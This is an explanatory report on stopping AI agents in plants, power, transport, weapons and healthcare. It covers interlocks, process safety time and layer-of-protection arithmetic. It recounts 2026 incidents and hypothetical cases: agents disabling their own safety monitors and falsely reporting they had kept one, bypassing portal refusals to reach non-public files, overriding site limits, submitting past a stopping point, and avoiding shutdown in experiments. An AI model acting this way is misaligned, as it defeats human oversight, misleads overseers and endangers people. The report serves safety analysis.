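# AI agents that ignore stop commands or safety interlocks in critical infrastructure, defence and healthcare

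## Stop commands, safety interlocks and the sectors that depend on them

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. Companies, hospitals and armed forces are connecting agents to systems that people's safety depends on, such as industrial plants, power grids, vehicles, weapons and patients' records. They need a way to halt an agent that is about to cause harm, even if it does not respond to a stop command. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from engineers, who had methods for stopping dangerous machinery long before language models existed.

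An agent's model (today usually a large language model, which learns from text to produce more of it) reads a description of the situation and produces a next step. The surrounding software carries out that step by running a command, sending a message or changing a setting, then returns the result to the model, which produces another step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, also lists outside data, memory and planning routines as parts of an agent. Some agents can also start sub-agents for pieces of a job. This makes stopping harder, because an order that halts the first agent does not necessarily reach its sub-agents.

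Plant engineers also use the term "AI agent" for a different kind of system. The agents in Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* are controllers that learned by trial and error, in a simulator, how to run a gas-treatment unit in Saudi Arabia. They don't take orders in words. An operator who wanted to stop using one would ordinarily switch its part of the process to another controller. An order to stop a language-model agent, by contrast, may be just more text in the model's input.

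### Orders, interlocks and safe states

A stop command is an order from a person or a supervising system to halt, pause or hand back control. It works only if the controller receives the order, interprets it and carries it out. A conventional machine interprets and carries out the order with a few lines of fixed code, while in a language-model agent both steps depend on what the model produces next. Training makes the model likely to comply but doesn't guarantee it. ASD's ACSC warns that, to pursue an objective, such agents may even bypass system-level instructions, which are the standing orders a developer or operator gives the model.

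A safety interlock is a device or piece of logic that blocks an action or forces a halt when a dangerous condition is present, whatever the controller is doing. An industrial boiler's burner has several. Its safeguard logic keeps fuel out of the furnace until fans have blown out any leftover gas. It also holds the main fuel valve shut until a sensor detects the pilot flame, and closes it if the flame goes out. The valve would stay shut however often an agent running the boiler requested fuel at the wrong moment.

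An interlock cannot reliably stop an agent whose account lets it edit the safeguard logic or switch that logic into a maintenance bypass. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, lists safety-process bypasses among the significant risks of bringing AI into operational technology, the computers and networks that sense and control physical equipment.

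An emergency-stop button that cuts the power combines features of a stop command and a safety interlock. A person decides to press it, as with a command, but the machine's controller plays no part in carrying it out. Much of the practical work on stopping AI agents consists of replacing commands that the agent must carry out itself with controls that, like this button, bypass the agent.

Halting the controller helps only if the equipment ends up in a safe state, a condition in which people can leave the equipment without it causing harm. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, describes the job of such a system as achieving or maintaining a safe state. These systems consist of sensors, logic and valves separate from the normal controls. For a large spinning motor, the safe state is typically standstill, as Analog Devices'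 *The Importance of Time* explains. But some equipment, such as a motor keeping an aeroplane in the air, cannot be made safe simply by switching it off.

Where switching off is not safe, the equipment needs a fallback, either manual operation or simpler automation, that can run it without the AI. CISA recommends a fallback for every AI-enabled process, with preset thresholds at which control reverts to it. In the same guidance, CISA notes that staff who rely on the AI lose the manual skills they would need during an outage. A plant can therefore have a documented fallback that the staff on duty don't know how to run.

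### The time available

Any method of stopping a machine has a limited time to work. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, describes process safety time as the period between a failure in the process or its controls and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Analog Devices quotes a slightly different wording, in which the period ends when the protective action must be complete. The second wording is safer for planning because the hazardous event can become unavoidable well before anything breaks.

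For a stop to work, four intervals have to fit inside that period:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to send the order + time to execute it < process safety time*

Execution of a stop command lasts until the physical process has stopped, even if the agent has already acknowledged the order. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a report that British regulators and industry drew up after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, similarly divides a human operator's response to an alarm into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. The operator has to finish all four steps before the point of no return. The report also advises planners to allow for the time that a newcomer would need, or an experienced operator who has never encountered that alarm.

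Its worked examples include a slow process, the filling of a 20-metre-high fuel tank at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. Filling should end when the level reaches 19.02 metres. If it does not, the control system and its operator have five minutes to end the transfer before the level reaches a high alarm at 19.22 metres. People then have another five minutes to stop the flow before an automatic trip at 19.42 metres. The trip has two minutes to shut everything off before the tank's floating roof strikes a stiffening spar at 19.5 metres. The process safety time is therefore about 12 minutes. If an agent in charge of the pumps ignored the first order to stop, somebody would have time to notice, try again and close a valve by another route, and the trip would still activate if nobody intervened.

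When the flame in a fuel-burning heater goes out, unburnt fuel keeps flowing into a hot chamber, and the safeguard controller may have about four seconds to shut the valve. A person can barely register an alarm in that time, let alone diagnose it. A human stop command would come too late even if the controller always obeyed, so the interlock has to detect the flame loss and shut the valve without human input.

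AI developers' own stopping times can be too long for critical infrastructure. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule under which OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is a false positive. OpenAI wrote the rule for models being developed and tested inside the company, where half an hour may be reasonable. At the fuel tank, taking half an hour to decide would overrun the deadline by 18 minutes, during which the pumps could deliver another 360 cubic metres of fuel.

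Noticing a problem can be the longest of the four intervals, and having a second AI agent watch for problems does not necessarily shorten it. The Swedish research institute RISE had AI agents monitor a simulated timber-drying kiln, diagnose faults and request actions within set limits. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* reports that a moisture sensor gradually began to give wrong readings and none of the models identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged, and no alarm went off. This was one kind of fault in one simulator, and people also find a slowly drifting sensor hard to detect. But if nobody notices a problem, the sum on the left of the inequality has no upper limit, and even a perfectly reliable stop button cannot prevent the damage.

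Agents also leave people less time to intervene. ASD's ACSC cautions that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring, and CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. CISA therefore advises operators to limit active AI control of plant equipment without a person in the loop. On a burner, however, a person in the loop would still be too late to intervene.

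### What makes a sector exposed

The equipment determines the process safety time, but the damage an agent can do in that time depends on where people deploy it and what they let it access or do. In the loss-of-control chapter of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name three such factors. Criticality is the importance of the systems or processes the AI interacts with, such as energy grids or financial systems. Access covers the resources and channels it can use to affect the world, such as an internet connection or external software tools. Permissions are the specific actions it is authorised to take, such as executing code or making payments.

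These factors come from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. Charlotte Stix is also in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*, so the agreement between the two documents should not count as independent confirmation.

The Apollo version is more precise. It replaces criticality with deployment context, which combines the environment with the intended use. An AI system that transliterates old documents in a military archive and one that works inside a targeting system are both in a military environment, but only the second is high-stakes. Stix and colleagues call a setting high-stakes only if a malfunction would have severe effects and if features such as complexity and a short time to respond make the malfunction likely to cascade. The second condition is equivalent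 to process safety time.

Their other two terms are affordances, the resources and opportunities in a system's surroundings that let it affect the world, and permissions, the authorisations to use its capabilities through those affordances. In a plant, an agent with a network route to a valve controller but a read-only account has the affordance but lacks permission to operate the valve. If it instead had an engineer's password but no network route, it would lack the affordance. An administrator can widen an account's permissions in a minute, and a thief can steal a password, but an agent with no connection to the controller cannot reach it until somebody builds one. CISA prefers designs that restrict affordances, in which the plant network pushes data out for the AI to analyse and the AI gets no standing connection back in.

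Both documents deal with disasters far larger than an overfilled tank. Bengio and colleagues address situations in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and Stix and colleagues exclude smaller mishaps that people can contain fairly easily. The factors still seem to apply to smaller cases because they describe the installation, not the model. Stix and colleagues chose them for the same reason, since researchers do not agree on which capabilities or tendencies, at what level, would lead an AI system to escape control, whereas a plant manager can already read a list of permissions.

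Stix and colleagues acknowledge that restricting an agent makes it less useful, and they expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen the restrictions over time. Neither set of factors covers whether the equipment can safely do without an agent that has stopped, which matters more in a hospital or on a motorway than in a data centre.

### Uses in 2026, deployed and proposed

The Fadhili plant is the clearest case of AI agents directly controlling a hazardous process. Aramco and the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa commissioned several agents on the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Engineers trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them to the unit one subsection at a time, then connected them to the existing control system, leaving its safety and interlock functions intact. Engineer Live reports preliminary savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and amine (the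 liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5 per cent in electricity.

Language-model agents mostly work further from the machinery. CISA places predictive models in the network layers closest to a plant's equipment and language models in the business systems above. It judges that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Its example of AI in vendors' products for the power sector is a model that predicts grid frequency for operators. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* describes the agents of 2026 as coordinators that flag what needs attention, route work and pick a technician, and says their adoption in production is limited. Adoption is somewhat further along in plant cybersecurity. In Honeywell's 2026 survey, as reported in Trend's *Honeywell*, 72 per cent of respondents used AI to detect threats on plant networks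 and 23 per cent let it run autonomously.

On 21 October 2026 Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced that they would develop industrial agents to "recommend or initiate corrective actions", in the words of Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. The companies say personnel will stay in control of critical decisions. If an agent only recommends an action, the operator still controls the equipment, but an agent that initiates actions needs a stop command and probably an interlock as well.

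Government advice is more cautious than practice. ASD's ACSC and its partners observe that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities", but in the same introduction they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Mission-critical uses seem hard to reconcile with that advice.

The table compares the six sectors. It includes AI controllers without a language model because they do most of the direct control today.

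| Sector | What an agent may do there | Who can order a stop | Which interlock exists | Is "off" safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants | In use: trained controllers adjust a gas-treatment unit; language-model agents coordinate maintenance. Proposed: agents that start corrective actions themselves. | Control-room operator | Safety instrumented system that closes valves or trips pumps | Usually, after an orderly shutdown |
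| Power | In use: models that forecast grid behaviour for operators. Proposed: agents that switch equipment or change generators' output without approval. | Grid or power-station control room | Protective relays that open circuit breakers on a fault | Often for one machine; not for the grid as a whole |
| Road transport | In use: driverless taxis that steer and brake with nobody at the wheel. Proposed: private cars that do so on any road. | Passenger, or the fleet's remote staff | Automatic emergency braking; backup brakes and steering | Not at speed; the car must first reach a safe place to stop |
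| Weapons | In use: munitions that home in on a target after launch; software that suggests targets. Proposed: agents that coordinate forces or select and attack targets over long periods. | Operator or commander, while the communication link holds | Arming and fuzing safeties; limits on area and time | Usually before launch, though it can leave defenders exposed; in flight it depends on the weapon |
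| Medical devices | In use: insulin pumps that adjust the dose from a glucose sensor, often with conventional algorithms. Proposed: learned controllers for anaesthesia or ventilation. | Patient, carer or clinician | Dose limits; automatic suspension of insulin when glucose is low | Sometimes, and often only briefly |
| Hospital software | In use: tools that draft notes and summarise records for a clinician to approve. Proposed: agents that order drugs and tests on their own. | Clinician, or the hospital's IT staff | Checks on dose, allergy and drug interaction, many of which a clinician can override | Usually, if staff can work without it |

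Process plants are in the best position because the interlock is separate from the controller and the equipment can usually sit idle safely. Switching off hospital software is tolerable, but its interlocks are weak because many of its checks are warnings that users can dismiss. Power and road transport have fast, well-tested protective devices, but triggering them can leave a city without electricity or a car stopped in a live lane.

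## How an AI agent can fail to stop, and what has been observed

A stop can fail at any point between the person who orders it and the equipment that has to stop. Several kinds of failure would happen even with a perfectly obedient model. Resistance, which people often picture, is also possible. A model resists when it receives a valid order to stop, interprets it correctly and acts to keep running anyway.

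### Six ways for a stop to fail

A stop command may reach the model late or not at all. Suppose an agent at a fuel depot starts a pumping routine that takes 20 minutes, and its software passes new messages to the model only between steps. If a supervisor types "stop" three minutes in, the message waits in a queue and the pumps run for another 17 minutes. A dropped radio link would have the same effect. Better training of the model wouldn't help, because the model hasn't yet received the command.

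Even when a stop order reaches an agent, the agent may not treat it as binding. A language-model agent takes in text from several sources, including the developer's standing rules, the user's task and any files or web pages it opens. Developers train models to give some sources more weight than others, partly because attackers plant false instructions in documents. An agent moving containers with a dockside crane could therefore dismiss a genuine order to halt as untrusted text because it arrived through a shared log. It could also accept the order but finish the lift first, because an earlier instruction forbade it to leave a load hanging. Or it could recognise the order as valid and carry on because its task was unfinished. Only the last agent is resisting the order, but a person near the crane could not tell which of the three had happened.

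Stopping an agent does not undo the changes it has made or cancel the actions it has started. At a waterworks, an agent might raise the chlorine setting in the afternoon and schedule extra doses for the night. If staff stop the agent at six o'clock, the dosing pump will still follow the new setting until somebody changes it back, even if the agent halts at once. Sub-agents can also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. To clean up, staff need a list of everything the agent started or changed, but unless other software kept a log, the only record may be in the agent they have just switched off.

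Sometimes an agent weakens a safeguard that blocks its task. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to restart a gas compressor that keeps tripping on high vibration. The agent could get it running by raising the vibration limit. It may report the change, but the next time a bearing starts to fail, the compressor will not trip until the damage is much worse.

A safeguard that nobody has altered can still fail to act if it receives false data or if something cancels its alarm. In a refrigeration plant, an agent clearing duplicate alarms could also silence the alarm for a real ammonia leak. An agent that fills gaps in sensor records with estimates could give a reactor's shutdown logic a normal-looking temperature when the reactor should be shut down. The drifting moisture sensor in RISE's simulated kiln had much the same effect, without any agent tampering with it.

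In the remaining case, the stop works but nobody can take over the agent's task. On a January night, for example, an operator might switch off the agent that balances the boilers of a town's heating network. The operator has watched the agent do this for two years but has never done it by hand, so the homes begin to cool.

A model that resisted shutdown could deliberately cause several of these failures by ignoring the stop order, leaving a sub-agent running, loosening a limit or silencing an alarm. Ordinary software faults and misread instructions could cause the same failures. This makes real incidents hard to classify, because investigators can usually establish what an agent did but not why.

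### Incidents in 2026

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents, while doing routine coding work inside the company, had weakened the internal system that monitors them for misbehaviour. In the case from 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that the agent treated an earlier instruction not to send messages on the company's workplace chat as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. The other agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, was copying code from another project. It removed the program's safety monitor to match the original, then told the user it had left the monitor in place.

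In the alerts case, the agent applied an instruction too widely. Most engineers told not to send chat messages would assume that security alerts were exempt. Neither agent had been ordered to stop. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company as saying that both agents "considered whether monitoring safeguards should be preserved" and then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

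OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company suggests that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence. It is also testing whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The false denial is harder to explain as benign, although models also make false statements about their own work by mistake.

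*Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not rate these cases among its most severe and listed no outside parties as affected. It is less clear how long the monitor was missing, because The Straits Times gives 6 October as the date it was removed, while The Pulse of NH gives it as the date the removal was discovered. OpenAI also found several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, which CNA describes as a gap in the company's oversight.

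METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue the evaluation group began for a report on February and March 2026, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Twenty-five combined overreach with some deception, but the agent did not take effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence in any of them. The October cases suggest that this no longer holds, at least for disabling monitors.

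On 18 June, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicine on the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused it some of the information, the agent found a way around the refusals. It reached non-public files and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, wrote files onto an internal server.

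Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact of the breach "relatively minor". OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The government was angrier about how long OpenAI took to report the breach. OpenAI noticed it in August, at least six weeks after it happened, during a wider review of its agents' activity. It notified the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, by emailing a public-facing disclosures mailbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that the company attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's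 *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will examine why.

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a more varied set of cases in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as given. When a university's online analysis tool returned an error, one model exploited a flaw in the university's server to complete its calculations. Another accessed public records for which the site's owner charges a fee.

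One of Anthropic's cases comes close to an ignored stop command. Claude Haiku 4.5 was filling in an online form under an instruction to stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The model misjudged where the stopping point was and doesn't seem to have resisted the instruction. An agent could make the same mistake on a plant's control screen, where some commands require confirmation and others take effect immediately.

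The same model sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the police as calling the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

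Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September. In its account of earlier incidents involving three Claude models, Anthropic says that Claude did not deliberately try to escape its test environment in any of them.

The published accounts of these incidents describe no injuries or damaged equipment. But the agents were working on code and websites, not operating machinery, so this is weak evidence about what a similar agent would do in a plant. The delays are more worrying, because in two of these cases the developer took weeks to notice that anything had happened, whereas the operators of the Buncefield-style fuel tank would have about 12 minutes.

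Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the companies whose agents were involved. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September with six initial reports, sets out a voluntary scheme. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on how hard developers look and what they decide to publish, so a rise in disclosures doesn't necessarily mean that agents are misbehaving more often.

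### Persistence and excess access

Both companies' explanations involve persistence, which also makes agents useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the use of a model trained for long tasks among the company's own staff. The model's persistence helped it solve difficult problems but also gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access after seeing failures that its earlier tests had not captured. It then added monitoring of entire tasks and restored limited access.

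Testing and training can both favour this behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that cybersecurity evaluations create selection pressure towards probing the surroundings and working around obstacles. Staff also run these evaluations many thousands of times, so even a rare behaviour is likely to turn up. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that some of Anthropic's training environments had rewarded models for getting around restrictions on their tools, and that the company is now fixing or removing those environments.

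A model with that training may treat a refusal as one more obstacle, even if it has no wish to survive or escape oversight. When a safety interlock blocks fuel to a burner, the agent running the boiler receives something much like the Medicare portal's refusal, and a persistent agent may look for another way to light the burner. Whether it finds one depends mostly on what it has access to.

On one view, the main fault in these incidents was that the agents had too many tools and credentials, and a better off switch would have changed little. The record from 2026 largely supports this. The agents acted before anybody noticed, and none carried on after a person ordered it to halt. The Medicare agent needed published figures, but its connection also let it probe a live government server and write files there. An agent that could only search a stored copy of the published statistics might have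 failed at its task, but it could not have broken into the portal.

The developers have responded by restricting their agents' access. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable. After its agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began building more isolated test environments and restricting internet access. The Tribune also reports that Anthropic thinks alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, may not be enough without restricted access and continuous monitoring. Stix and colleagues had argued for limiting affordances and permissions before any of these incidents.

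However, limiting the permissions on an agent's own account is not always enough. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude used working credentials that a local government's website sent to every visitor's browser. Anthropic had not issued them, so a review of the agent's permissions would not have found them. Preventing this required restricting the agent's network connection. OpenAI's coding agents are harder to restrict because they need to edit code to do their job. The remedy for them is probably to run the monitor where they cannot edit it.

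An agent with restricted access still needs a way to be stopped. An agent that runs a pump must have access to the pump, and somebody has to be able to halt it if it goes wrong while using that access. Tight permissions also don't help when a supervisor's order is stuck in a queue or when the operator has never balanced the boilers by hand.

### What shutdown experiments can show

In laboratory tests, some leading models have avoided a shutdown that would have interrupted their task, sometimes even after being told to allow it. People disagree about what to conclude from these results.

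Part of the worry comes from an older theoretical argument that agents with very different goals would all have a reason to avoid shutdown, because an agent can hardly achieve a goal after it has been switched off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent may have several goals, and if one of them is respect for what people want, it can outweigh whatever the agent would gain by staying on. The argument therefore needs further assumptions about which goals an agent has and how much weight each carries. Experiments might provide that information, depending on how well they were done and how far their results generalise.

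Thorstad accepts that some current models avoid shutdown in some situations, and does not expect sceptics to deny that some future models will too unless developers intervene. He objects to inferring from this that future models will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He gives four reasons for caution, all based on Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues' study of 13 models, which he considers the most comprehensive.

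The models in that study were solving mathematics problems, so they did no significant harm by continuing. The study also covered only one task, and philosophers of science warn against drawing broad conclusions from a single study. The cases of resistance came largely from one model, Grok 4. Thorstad thinks most of the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

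His fourth reason comes from tests of three leading models by researchers at Google DeepMind. When the researchers clarified the instructions by explaining how to comply, the models no longer avoided shutdown at all. The avoidance also disappeared when the researchers told the models they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted harder after being told this. The result fits better with the explanation that the models had conflicting instructions and gave priority to the task.

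These reasons are strong against a forecast of catastrophe, but they are less reassuring for somebody running a plant. Thorstad's point about the 13 models helps a buyer who is still choosing between them, but not a plant that has already installed one that resists shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues also found that Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 2 per cent of the time when instructed that shutdown took priority over everything else, a failure rate that would worry most engineers if a safety device had it.

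Clear instructions are also harder to guarantee at work than in an experiment. An operator in an emergency has no time to explain an order, although engineers can write the reasons into the agent's standing instructions beforehand. OpenAI's October cases are consistent with Thorstad's diagnosis, since both agents misapplied instructions written without monitoring in mind. But most workplace instructions are written that way, and the Haiku 4.5 case suggests that an agent can get even an explicit stopping point wrong.

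Four months before Thorstad's paper appeared, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, made a case for taking the findings more seriously. *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. Analysts list in advance the behaviours that would signal a threat, called indicators, and then look for documented examples, called indications. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators, including deception, acquiring resources without authorisation, and self-preserving behaviour such as avoiding shutdown.

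Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist". They still argue for monitoring, because the worst outcome would be so bad that even a 5 per cent chance of it should make the risk a priority for governments. They also point to accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, in which extensively tested complex systems behaved in ways that their operators could not correct in time. These accidents are closer to the hazards of a plant or a hospital than extinction scenarios are, and the comparison does not depend on a machine having goals of its own.

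Their scale runs from Level 0, where nobody has observed any indicators, to Level 5, where control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures no longer work. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. At Level 3, several incidents in real use form a consistent pattern.

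The later incidents of 2026 do not fit this scale neatly. The Medicare breach happened during an internal test, which would suggest Level 1, but the agent broke into a real government server. OpenAI's monitoring cases occurred during real work inside the company. The record seems to support at least Level 2. There is some case for Level 3, because agents from two developers repeatedly worked around restrictions to finish a task. But that pattern concerns persistence and unauthorised access, and there is much less evidence from real use of agents refusing to shut down.

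The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they address different questions. Thorstad asks whether the experiments justify a belief about future catastrophe, while Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask whether they justify monitoring, which takes much less evidence. The findings also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has reported substantial progress since its 2025 tests, in which models in fictional companies used blackmail, though its researchers still find harmful behaviour in other simulated workplaces.

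The remaining disagreement is mostly about the drawbacks of precautions. Thorstad argues that the technical solutions designed to make a model accept shutdown impose a high "safety tax", which means that the model performs worse at everything else. That is a good reason to want strong evidence before redesigning a model. It is a much weaker reason to object to a valve that closes independently of the model, because the agent can remain just as capable while the valve is open.

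## Industrial plants: safety systems that act without the controller

Safety interlocks are one of several layers of protection in a process plant. If an AI agent ignores a stop command, people's safety depends partly on whether the agent can disable more than one layer at once.

### One hazard and four layers of protection

In some reactors, two liquids react and give off heat and gas. If they flow in too fast, the mixture heats up, the reaction accelerates and the pressure may rise until the vessel bursts. A plant might have four layers of protection against this.

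The normal control system measures the pressure and adjusts the feed valve and the cooling water to hold it at, say, 2 bar. An AI agent would usually work in this layer, either moving the valves or choosing the targets that the control system follows. This layer corrects most disturbances, such as an unusually warm delivery of one of the liquids, before any other layer has to act.

If the pressure reaches 2.3 bar, an alarm sounds, and an operator has to work out what is wrong and cut the feed. If an agent controls the feed, the operator could order it to stop or bypass it by closing the valve from the control panel. The operator is the slowest of the four layers but the only one that can diagnose a problem nobody planned for.

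When the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, the safety instrumented system (SIS) opens a valve to keep the vessel from rupturing. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) uses a case like this, in which the valve has to open within two seconds, in an overview of IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety systems. A sensor measures the pressure, a small computer called a logic solver compares it with the limit, and the valve lets the gas out. As with the burner's interlock, the agent plays no part in this.

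The last layer is a relief valve, in which a spring holds a disc shut until the pressure reaches a set level, perhaps 3 bar, and pushes it open. The valve has no electronics, so an agent cannot alter it over a network. But it releases whatever is in the vessel, which may be toxic or flammable. It can also clog, and a runaway reaction can produce gas faster than the valve can release it. Plants therefore try to end the emergency before the relief valve opens.

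Letting the SIS share the control system's pressure sensor could save a plant money, but one broken sensor could then cause an emergency and disable the protection against it. Suppose the sensor sticks at 1.8 bar. The control system opens the feed valve further to bring the pressure back up to 2 bar, and the real pressure climbs. The SIS also reads 1.8 bar, so it does nothing. Sharing a valve is just as dangerous, because if the feed valve has jammed open, the SIS cannot close it to cut off the feed. If the two systems shared a computer, one crash could disable both.

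Keeping the two systems separate also helps keep the trip limit out of reach of an agent that can change the control system's settings. The SIS should also stay tripped until a person resets it. Otherwise an agent could restart the feed as soon as the pressure fell, and do so again after every trip. Plants normally also have a push button that operates the SIS valve directly, without passing through the logic solver, so an operator can still open the valve if a person or an agent has tampered with the logic.

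### Putting numbers on the layers

A safety function is one complete job, such as opening the vent valve at 2.6 bar. Engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. IEC 61508 groups PFDs into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times stricter than the one below. The table takes its PFD bands from itemis, a software company, and its risk-reduction factors (one divided by the PFD) from IEC.

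| Level | PFD | Risk-reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

In IEC's pressure-vessel example, the safety function has to reduce the risk by a factor of 150. It must therefore fail no more than about once in 150 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. The rating covers the whole chain from sensor to valve, so a highly reliable logic solver cannot make up for a valve that sticks.

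The bands are less informative about software. itemis explains that the numbers apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, and that nobody can put a meaningful probability on a mistake in the specification or the program. IEC 61508 deals with those mistakes by setting requirements for the development process at each level. Such mistakes are common. IEC cites a study in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) examined 34 control-system incidents and traced 44 per cent of the failures mainly to the specification and 20 per cent to changes made after the plant had started up. A failure caused by an agent raising a trip limit would fall into the second group.

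To estimate how often every protection will fail on the same occasion, plants use layer of protection analysis:

*accident frequency = frequency of the initiating fault × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …*

The initiating fault is whatever would lead to the accident if nothing intervened. Chambers (2016), of HSE's laboratory, describes the result of the calculation as a frequency that the plant compares with its target. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) explains how to run the calculation in reverse, turning the risk reduction still needed to meet the target into the PFD that the SIS has to achieve.

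Beedle (2020) gives the example of a vessel that could overfill in two ways. Its level control might fail (0.1 times a year), or an operator might make a mistake while filling it by hand during start-up (0.2 times a year). Without other protection, the vessel would overfill about three times a decade. The company's target was at most one resulting death in a million years, so the protections together had to reduce the frequency by a factor of 300,000. Even a SIL 4 function could not do that alone, which is one reason plants combine several layers of protection.

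Multiplying the PFDs like this is valid only if the layers are independent. Chambers's rules require each layer to be independent of the initiating fault as well as of the other layers. If an AI agent caused the emergency, a stop command that the agent has to carry out is not an independent layer, and a careful analyst would give it no credit. An operator who closes the valve from the panel counts as a separate layer, provided the agent has not silenced the alarm.

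### An agent that defeats two layers at once

Suppose an AI agent runs the reactor and causes 0.1 dangerous demands a year, or one every ten years. Beedle uses the same rate for an ordinary control loop, citing the standard for process plants, but an agent's real rate could be quite different. Suppose also that the operator's stop fails 1 time in 10 and the SIS fails 1 time in 1,000, the best performance in the SIL 2 band. These figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The relief valve comes in later.

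If the layers are independent, the accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001, or once in 100,000 years.

Now suppose that in 1 per cent of those demands the agent has already disabled the SIS, perhaps because earlier trips kept interrupting its task. The SIS then fails every time in that 1 per cent of cases and 1 time in 1,000 in the rest. Its average PFD becomes:

*0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099*

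The accident frequency rises about 11-fold. If the agent also ignores the operator's stop command whenever it has disabled the SIS, nothing is left to prevent the accident, and the frequency rises to about 100 times the original.

| Case | Calculation | Accidents a year | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| Agent has disabled the SIS in 1% of demands | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01099 | 0.00011 | 9,100 years |
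| Agent also ignores the stop in those cases | 0.1 × (0.99 × 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.01) | 0.00101 | 990 years |

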